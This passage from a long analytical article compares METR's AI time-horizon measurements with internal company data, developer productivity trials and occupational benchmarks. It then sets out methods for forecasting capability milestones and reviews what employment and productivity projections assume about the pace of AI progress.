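Another reply is that some requests at work are impossible. An agent can't find a bug that doesn't exist or make a bad idea produce a good result, whereas a benchmark is meant to contain only possible tasks. If 15% of OpenAI's requests were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 33 minutes instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would be 75 minutes. Naam's ratio of 33 implies a benchmark estimate of about 6.6 hours, so a fivefold gap would remain even at 30%. Nobody has published the true share of impossible requests.

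Some critics reply that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's models have caught up with OpenAI's on the ECI and are now improving faster. Such a lead could affect Naam's comparison with the whole industry's frontier, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with their own benchmark results. The lead would also have to be about 25 index points, or almost two years of progress at 14 points a year, to explain a 33-fold gap.

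Anthropic has published no comparable success rates. It reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and that the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% figure can't be converted into a time horizon.

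#### Whose time the hours measure

Differences in how METR and OpenAI measure human time could explain much of the remaining gap. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers in its small comparison. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for someone who knows the company's code, a task it rates at two hours could take 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. This alone would reduce the 18-fold gap at 50% success to a factor of 3.6 at most, and might close it.

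Naam is right that nobody should plan as if a 40-hour horizon meant 40 hours of an experienced colleague's work, and that AI succeeds reliably only on far shorter tasks. But the internal data don't show that METR's trend is wrong, because they are consistent with AI improving quickly on both benchmark tasks and real work while starting from a much lower level on real work.

### Trials with software developers

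Delegation records show whether an agent finished a task but not whether the person using it saved time. To measure time saved, researchers need to compare similar tasks done with and without AI. METR ran the best-known trial of this kind from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on.

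In the trial, the developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved about 20%. This casts doubt on any estimate of time saved that relies only on users' reports. The developers knew their projects very well, so AI had less to add than it might for a newcomer, and they used tools from early 2025.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 but announced in February 2026 that the results were unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Others left out tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). Both choices make AI look less useful than it is.

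Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six. The true saving is two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is half an hour out of seven, or 7%.

The raw data suggested that AI saved returning developers 18% of their time and new recruits 4%, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns against quoting the 18% as a finding. METR thinks developers in early 2026 probably worked faster with AI, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much, as quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026).

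Many developers now also run several agents at once, which makes time per task a poor measure. If someone completes three two-hour tasks in parallel in three hours, each task appears to take longer, even though the person's output has doubled.

Epoch AI avoided this difficulty by measuring output per day in the public code of OpenAI's Codex. For each accepted change, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce it without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours. If the estimates are right, no unaided person could have done that work in one day. But the estimates come from AI models and measure the effort of writing code, which may not match its value.

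### Work outside software

Two tests from autumn 2025 extend the comparison to other professions. In September OpenAI introduced GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based its tasks on their own work, and other experts compared the AI's work with a person's without knowing which was which. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the person in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

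A month after GDPval, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects ranged from video animation to architecture, and half took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

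The gap between 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index reflects different kinds of work, not models released years apart. GDPval gives the model the relevant files and clear instructions for one piece of work. The Remote Labor Index requires a complete project, often in several file formats, and one serious fault can make it fail. Tests like GDPval help planners judge whether AI can draft a document for a professional to check, while the Remote Labor Index is closer to handing over a whole project. The 2.5% score is too old to show what agents can do in December 2026, but the gap still shows how much results depend on the choice of test.

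### A checklist for discounting a benchmark gain

A planner can turn a rise in a test score into a rough estimate for a particular workplace in seven steps.

1. Find the share of working hours that resembles the test. Leave out time spent deciding what to do, talking to clients and waiting.
2. Check whether the test supplied context that the agent won't have at work, and whether the human times came from newcomers or from people who knew the job.
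3. Replace the automatic pass mark with the standard that a customer or manager would apply. If no data exist, have experienced staff review a sample, with human work mixed in.
4. Include the time people spend briefing the agent, checking its work and redoing failures.
5. Set the success rate the job needs. Where mistakes are costly or hard to notice, don't use a 50% horizon, and treat an 80% horizon as a rough guess.
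6. Keep the mix of tasks constant when measuring improvement over time.
7. Repeat the estimate with each important new model, because a discount measured on last year's agents may be far too large.

Suppose a benchmark score for fixing software bugs rises from 40% to 70%, and a software team spends 30% of its working hours on such fixes. A fix takes a person two hours, while briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If reviewers would accept half of the fixes that pass the benchmark's checks, the useful success rate rises from 20% to 35%.

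With the old model, the expected time per fix is 2.1 hours, so AI saves no time. With the new model, it is 1.8 hours, which saves 10% of the time spent on fixes and 3% of the team's total hours. If reviewers accept 80% of passing fixes instead of half, the new model's success rate is 56% and the team saves about 9% of its hours. Spending a few days reviewing the agent's work would therefore improve the plan more than getting a more precise benchmark score.

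## Forecasting when the next limit will be passed

Discounting a benchmark gain shows what AI can do at work today. People who plan a year or more ahead also need to estimate when AI will pass a current limit. Making a forecast that others can check takes five steps.

1. Write a question that a stranger could settle. Fix the measure, the number, who reports it and the closing date.
2. Work out how far the frontier is from the limit, and extrapolate at two or three plausible rates.
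3. Widen the range to allow for error in the starting value and for a possible change in the trend.
4. State percentiles, meaning the dates by which AI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing the limit.
5. Score the forecast when the answer comes in, and keep the scores.

### A working month as the limit

For a limit of one working month, or 167 hours, the question could be "When will METR first publish a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours?" The question needs a rule for changes to the tasks, because a revision can change a model's horizon, as it did for GPT-5. It also needs a rule for what happens if METR stops publishing horizons. In March, Cotra thought METR might struggle to create tasks hard enough to measure the best agents through the end of 2026.

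In February 2026 the starting point was Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours:

doublings needed = log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

months needed = doublings needed × doubling time

At METR's three published doubling times, that takes about 27 months (May 2028) if the doubling time is 7 months, 16 months (June 2027) if it is 4.3, or 14 months (April 2027) if it is 3.6. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the table also shows the months needed from each end.

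| Doubling time | From 5.3 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35 | 27 | 9 |
| 4.3 months | 21 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.6 months | 18 | 14 | 5 |

At a doubling time of 4.3 months, uncertainty about the starting value shifts the forecast date by almost 16 months. Uncertainty about the rate, starting from 12 hours, shifts it by 13 months. The two matter about equally here, but the rate matters more for distant limits, because an error in the rate affects every doubling on the way, while the interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings however far away the limit is. For a limit of 2,000 hours, a working year, the choice of rate shifts the date by 25 months, and the starting value still shifts it by 16. Measuring today's models better therefore helps most with forecasts for close limits.

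By September GPT-6 Astra had reached a horizon of about 40 hours, 2.1 doublings short of the limit. The two faster rates give June and April 2027, as they did in February. The slowest now gives November 2027, half a year earlier than its February forecast, because the horizon has grown faster than that rate.

#### Widening the range

The middle rate puts the date about 9 months after September 2026. If Astra's true horizon could be half or twice the estimate, the date could move by one doubling, or 4.3 months, in either direction. The other two rates would bring it forward by 1.4 months or delay it by 5.6. If the two errors are unrelated, their sizes combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

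earlier by √(4.3² + 1.4²) ≈ 4.5 months

later by √(4.3² + 5.6²) ≈ 7.1 months

Treating these as the 10th and 90th percentiles gives a range from late January 2027 to January 2028.

The trend could also break. Suppose there is a 15% chance that horizons start to double only once a year and a 15% chance that they double every 2.5 months. Combining these cases with the main one gives a 10% chance that the next limit will be passed by January 2027, a 50% chance by June 2027 and a 90% chance by July 2028. Including the possible breaks barely changes the first two dates but moves the last one back by six months. Both 15% figures are guesses, and readers can substitute their own.

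Cotra argues that the faster case is worth taking seriously at this length because a month-long software project usually consists of smaller pieces, whereas writing one command or fixing one bug is hard to divide among several people. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage the others and make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

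Publication adds a delay too. METR published its figure for GPT-6 Astra about two months after the model came out, so a forecast of when a result will be published needs a date about two months later than a forecast of when the model will come out.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is a common way to mark a forecast of a yes-or-no question:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

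Under this scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports it has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% instead would raise the expected score to 0.30, which is worse.

We can score percentiles in the same way by turning them into yes-or-no claims. On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The table shows how these percentiles would score under two possible results.

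| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Cotra's probability | Score if it is 50 hours | Score if it is 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 15 hours | 80% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Above 24 hours | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Above 40 hours | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.31 | 0.11 |

Astra's September result makes the first outcome more likely, and a score of 0.31 is worse than the score for answering 50% to every question. It would still be weak evidence that Cotra is a bad forecaster, because all three claims concern the same number and one surprise counts against all of them. A score means little until it covers many unrelated questions.

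The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra set the median forecast at 24 because growth might recently have sped up. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks, and in March Cotra guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. The first forecast was too low, since Astra has already reached 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from there, it will end the year at nearly 80 hours, so the second may turn out too high.

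### Tournaments and panels

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% a year later, but the score was about 50%. On the log-odds scale, which converts scores into a measure of ability, the improvement was almost four times what they expected.

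In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI won gold in July 2025. Sarma and colleagues note that the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI's risks after months of structured discussion. They take this as a sign that skill at forecasting short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away.

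The institute now runs a standing panel. In its first results (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of AI companies, who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

The institute asked the panel about METR's 80% horizon in a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the horizon was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's median answers.

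| Group | Longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December requires a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027. For it to take until 2030, the doubling time would suddenly have to lengthen to more than two years. Medians for separate questions need not match exactly, but a gap this wide suggests that many experts didn't extrapolate from their first answer when they gave their second.

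AI progressed faster than both answers predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts the three-hour mark as reached in April. Astra's 80% horizon is probably between 7 and 10 hours, so AI may already have passed the limit that the experts expected to last until 2030.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Large surveys cover more people, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A question that sounds almost the same, about automating all human labour, gave a date 69 years later, 2116. A survey one year earlier had put the two dates at 2060 and 2164.

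Turning the answers into a single date also takes judgement. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Suppose one person gives a 90% chance by 2040 and two others give 20%. The mean is 43% and the median is 20%, so the choice of method alone can move the combined date by decades.

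If a survey's questions and methods stay the same, these weaknesses affect the dates themselves more than how the dates change from one survey to the next. Sarma and colleagues describe a suspected habit of predicting human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, whenever the question is asked, though the data behind it are limited. That habit would push the dates later as the years pass. The recent dates moved earlier, which is better evidence that researchers changed their minds.

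Forecasters still didn't revise their forecasts enough. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers gave forecasts in December 2024 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class, and their median date was about 2054. Todd notes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

### Where forecasters were too slow and too fast

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Two of the scenario's creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, checked its early forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The table compares some of these forecasts with others from the same period.

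| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (AI 2027) | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 81% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 (AI 2027) | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% a year early |
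| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The forecasts were too fast for a test on which models already scored 72%, and too slow for tests on which models still had far to go. People who think in percentage points will make both errors when scores follow an S-curve. Todd admits missing that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. AI 2027 predicted a rise from 72% to 85%, which is also about the same step on an S-curve, even though it covers 13 percentage points and the rise from 2% to 4% covers only 2. Faults in SWE-bench Verified's answer checks probably held its scores down too.

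A second cause, according to Todd, is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd's own forecasts often fell about halfway between the old rate and the new one, which was too low because the new rate continued. Company leaders came closer than most, and Todd finds that it worked fairly well to assume that what they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

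Lifland and Kokotajlo convert forecast errors into a pace, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 0.65, and by August the project put it at 0.7 to 0.9. For METR's 80% horizon, the pace was 1.04 against the trajectory the forecasters had intended and 0.66 against the one on their published graph, which contained an error. Forecasters should therefore publish their numbers along with the chart so that others can grade the forecast fairly.

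Accurate forecasts of next year's benchmark scores are little evidence that a forecaster is right about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasts from people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with forecasts from people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. People who expect the same test scores can still disagree about how much will follow from them.

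### How the AI Futures Project gets from horizons to dates

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, also maintains a mathematical model. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The original model estimated the date in three steps:

1. Choose the time horizon that such an AI would need.
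2. Estimate how much effective compute a model needs to reach that horizon. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a result doubles it.
3. Project when a leading company will have that much, allowing for the help that AI gives its researchers.

Later stages cover AI's judgement about which experiments to run, called research taste, and then the feedback as better AI builds better AI.

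The first step has a large effect on the answer. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. It cut the required horizon from three years of work to one and the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Simple extrapolation from 12 hours in February 2026 gives a similar change:

three years, 6,000 hours: 9.0 doublings × 5.5 months ≈ 49 months, or March 2030

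one year, 2,000 hours: 7.4 doublings × 4.25 months ≈ 31 months, or September 2028

Half or nearly half of the shift comes from changing the required horizon, and nobody can measure what horizon is required. In August the AI Futures Project called this a huge weakness of the method, since it isn't clear that any finite horizon would be enough.

It therefore added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20:

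log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months

That gives May 2028. With Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 for current uplift, it would take 44 months. The endpoint is clearer for uplift than for the time horizon, but the starting value is much less certain because most uplift estimates rely on what staff report.

A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index. All three methods gave similar dates, which the project team found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weak evidence, though, because the same few people chose the inputs. They tried to choose them without looking at the results first but concede that they may have been biased without noticing.

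### The November 2026 update

Within three months, METR's assessment of Anthropic contradicted the model's forecast. Lifland and colleagues estimate from the assessment that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of that happening by November 2026 was less than 4%.

They responded with several new estimates of when AI would reach the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

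| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's reported speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up that comes with each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep the old model, but only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

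The last method runs the model many times with different inputs and keeps only the runs in which AI's contribution in November 2026 is close to 1.7. Such a contribution was very unlikely under the old model, so the remaining runs are extreme. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. If Anthropic's total speed-up were 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be only 1.24. Requiring the runs to also match a contribution of 1.2 in May gives later dates.

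The update's authors all now expect this milestone in 2027. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Cotra finds that simply extrapolating a self-reinforcing acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

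#### What the critics dispute

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes much of the update's reasoning from that speedup. METR studied the automation of AI research, and its results don't show that an automated AI researcher could quickly learn every other profession. Learning them might require data that exist only outside AI companies. This objection applies to the forecast for white-collar work, not to the forecast date for an automated AI researcher.

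The second objection applies to both. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but according to Tadepalli it did not rule out compute for experiments. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to give them more chips, and doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Some of that speedup would still be an indirect effect of AI, but it would depend on a supply of chips that can't keep jumping above trend.

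Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing AI. Answers from OpenAI's researchers imply a speed-up factor of only about 1.3. However, they were comparing against an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than no AI, so 1.3 leaves out whatever that model already contributed. The true figure is probably higher, as Tadepalli also expects, though perhaps not by much.

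Naam criticizes the horizons themselves. The original AI 2027 curve is 111 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 114 times Google's. These ratios have the same weaknesses as Naam's comparison with METR's horizons, so they are a poor test of the scenario's growth rate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small differences in acceleration shift the dates a lot. That estimate seems more defensible than near-certainty in either direction, because so much of the update depends on one company's partly redacted record.

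### What extrapolation leaves out

In an April 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues forecast that agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s if METR's seven-month trend held, and in late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration persisted. GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about a working week in September 2026, at or slightly before the start of that second range.

Critics of extrapolation mainly object that it assumes continuity. It can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and a measure that companies aim for may stop tracking the ability it stood for. Models of what drives AI progress avoid some of these problems but need inputs that nobody knows well. Cotra's 2020 model compared AI training with the computing capacity of the brain and gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI. Versions of such models with updated trends give about 2030. Prediction markets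 react faster than surveys, but they need an outcome precise enough to settle bets. That usually means an easier target, so their dates tend to be earlier.

Politics can also break a trend. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical forecasts mostly held up, including that chatbots would write out their reasoning and then become agents, but its political and cultural forecasts mostly didn't. Nardo expects politics and economics to matter more from now on, which would make good technical forecasters less reliable.

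For these reasons, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around a single date. In the working-month example, a planner would prepare for January 2027 and July 2028 as well as June 2027. Scenarios can also cover events that trend lines leave out, such as a government halting the largest training runs. However, a detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Giving each scenario a probability, and scoring that probability afterwards, helps to limit this error.

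## Putting the pace into employment plans

A forecast of when AI will pass a limit does not tell an employer, a college or a government how many people an occupation will need. AI might be able to do a task in 2028, and most employers might still pay people to do it in 2035. To get from the first date to a number of jobs, a planner has to estimate five things:

1. Tasks: the share of the job's hours that goes to each kind of task.
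2. Ability: when AI can do each task as reliably as the job requires.
3. Adoption lag: how long employers take to start using AI for a task after it becomes able to do it.
4. Cost: whether AI is cheaper than a person once the employer has paid for installation, supervision and mistakes.
5. Demand: how much more of the service customers want, especially if it becomes cheaper.

The pace of AI progress directly determines only when AI can do a task. It also indirectly affects cost, because newer models often do the same work for less money, and it may shorten the delay before employers adopt AI if better systems are easier to install. But adoption also depends on contracts, budgets, training and regulation, which may not move faster when AI does. Higher demand can fully offset the effect on jobs. If AI halves the hours needed to serve each customer and the number of customers doubles, employment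 stays the same.

### Exposure scores

Planners often start from an exposure score, an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The most widely cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). For that paper, people and a language model reviewed the tasks the US Department of Labor lists for each occupation and counted a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality.

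Some tasks met this standard with a language model alone, while others also needed software built around one, so the scores come in several versions that count the second group differently. Suppose a job has ten equal tasks, of which three are exposed to a model alone and four more need the extra software. The job scores 30% if only the first group counts, 70% if both count fully, and 50% if the second group gets half weight.

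Eloundou and colleagues did not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. Their grading rules referred to models like GPT-3.5, though the capabilities they had seen in GPT-4 also strongly motivated the work. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the scores measure what was technically feasible in early 2023, and that people who reuse them often leave out the original cautions.

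A fixed exposure score becomes outdated in two ways. A task that AI couldn't do in 2023 stays rated as unexposed until someone grades it again. A task already rated as exposed keeps the same rating even if AI goes from halving the time it takes to doing it unaided, which is the change that matters most for jobs.

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which projects US employment, published its own *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. They combine three theoretical scores with two measures of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. None of the theoretical scores is based on AI more recent than mid-2023. The bureau also converts every score into a rank among occupations, which removes information about the pace of progress. If AI became able to do twice as many tasks in every occupation, no occupation's rank would change. The categories can help a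 student compare two careers, but the bureau warns against reading them as forecasts of employment, wages or adoption.

In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, introduced its AI Capability Indicators, which grade AI from level 1 to level 5 in nine areas, such as language, problem solving and handling objects. A planner can write down the level each task needs and check the list again whenever the OECD raises a grade, without regrading thousands of tasks. But AI can improve a great deal within one level, so the grades are better for updating a plan than for measuring speed.

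### A broad rise across ordinary tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech tested 41 language models on realistic examples of more than 6,000 ordinary work tasks from the Department of Labor's list. People with experience of the work made over 60,000 ratings of the answers. An answer succeeded if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

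The title refers to two ways AI could spread through work. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at short and long tasks alike. A wave occurs when AI's success rate drops steeply as tasks get longer, and a tide occurs when it drops slowly.

Mertens and colleagues found that making a task ten times as long lowered a 60% success rate by only 6.6 percentage points. At that rate, a model that succeeds on 60% of 25-minute tasks would succeed on about 51% of eight-hour ones. On METR's software tasks, by contrast, GPT-5's success curve falls from 80% to 26% over the same range. The researchers think the difference may come from the kind of work, since METR's original tasks mostly have one correct result and office tasks often don't.

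The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. If the trend continues, the success rate by 2030 will reach 88% to 97% if the work only has to be minimally acceptable, and 78% to 91% if it has to be better than the average worker's.

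The length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than on METR's tasks. That figure is misleading for a planner, because when the curve is nearly flat, a small gain in success corresponds to a huge gain in length. The log-odds of success give a better idea of the speed:

(12 / 2.7) × log₁₀ 2 × 0.27 ≈ 0.36 a year

Here 0.27 is the drop in log-odds for each tenfold increase in task length. Mertens and colleagues calculate a drop of 1.08 from METR's original data. Combined with METR's doubling time of 4.3 months, that gives a gain in log-odds of about 0.9 a year. AI therefore improved less than half as fast on ordinary tasks as on METR's, although the doubling time for ordinary tasks was shorter.

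Average success also varied by kind of work: 50% on legal tasks, 56% on computing and mathematical tasks, and 64% on office and administrative tasks. These rates probably overstate what AI could have done in a real workplace at the time, because the models received all the information they needed and the test left out tasks where GPT-4's estimate of the time AI would save was below 10%. On the other hand, the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer and couldn't open files or use other software, as agents now can.

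The researchers call their projection for 2030 an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. But their data end in the third quarter of 2025, just before the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic, so success could also rise faster than they project.

The study concludes that AI is unlikely to take over large groups of tasks from one year to the next, which would give governments several years to prepare. That is reasonable for any single task, but a gradual rise in ability can still change a job abruptly. In mid-2024 the best models succeeded on 67% of the shortest tasks in the study and 44% of the longest. If the log-odds of success rise by 0.36 a year, performance on the longest tasks is only about two and a half years behind performance on the shortest. For an employer who requires 90% success, tasks lasting minutes and tasks lasting days would become suitable for AI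 within that short period of each other, leaving few tasks to move people into.

### What the official and academic projections assume

Projections of jobs and growth treat the pace of AI very differently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) cover jobs in each occupation, while the Congressional Budget Office (2026) projects output and the federal budget. In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by adding up the gains from individual tasks. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, extended that method for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the world economy.

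| Projection | Assumed speed | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, August 2026 | Technology advances at its historical rate | 2035 | US employment up 3.5%, office support jobs down 4.0% |
| Congressional Budget Office, February 2026 | AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth | 2036 | US output 1% higher than without AI |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Exposure fixed at 20% of the economy | Ten years | Productivity about 0.7% higher |
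| Arnon, September 2025 | Exposure starts at 40%, savings rise slowly, adoption follows earlier technologies | 2035 | US output 1.5% higher |
| *GATE*, March 2025 | Automation follows growth in computing power | No fixed year | World output grows 12% a year once AI does 40% of tasks |

#### Jobs by occupation

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects past relationships forward and adjusts an occupation for AI only where it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change. It states that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it has in the past. It also assumes full employment in the final year of its projections, so if AI raised productivity by the same percentage in every industry, the projected number of jobs would not change, however large the percentage. Only differences between industries would matter, and the agency has no data to estimate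 them.

The share of an occupation's work that AI could do is a poor guide to its future employment. Arnon estimates that AI could do 76% of the work in office support and 63% in computing and mathematics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that office support will lose 752,100 jobs by 2035. It projects 7.3% growth in computing and mathematical jobs over the same period because it expects demand for software and AI to keep rising. TechInformed lists much steeper projected declines for some individual occupations, with word processors and typists falling by 34% and data entry keyers by 26%.

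#### The federal budget

The Congressional Budget Office's figure of 0.1 percentage points a year is for total factor productivity, the output the economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Over ten years it adds up to about 1%, which matches the extra output that Fortune (2026) reports from the agency's February outlook.

The July paper *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) tests much faster rates. Three of its scenarios add another 0.5 points a year, which raises output by about 5% after a decade and 16% after three decades. In one of the three, the number of workers also falls by 2%. A fourth scenario adds a full point a year and has 6% fewer workers. The paper assumes these job losses, so planners can't use it to estimate how many jobs would be lost at a given speed. Elmendorf, a former director of the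 Congressional Budget Office, told Columbia Gorge News that a forecast made now should include a bigger boost from AI than the official 0.1 points.

Other scenarios assume no overall loss of jobs. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes one in which US productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the last decade. In this scenario, workers move gradually into new jobs and full employment continues.

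#### Adding up tasks

Acemoglu's method multiplies four numbers, and Arnon adds a fifth for adoption:

gain = exposed share × share worth automating × labour saving × labour's share of income × adoption

Acemoglu treated 20% of the economy as exposed to AI, and Arnon treated 40%. Both used the same 2023 ratings, but Acemoglu left out tasks where AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work. Different readings of the same ratings can therefore double the result, even before accounting for the pace of AI progress.

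Both assumed that it would pay to automate only 23% of the exposed tasks. That figure comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, so it may not apply to language models, which need much less special equipment. If the right figure were 46%, the gain would double again.

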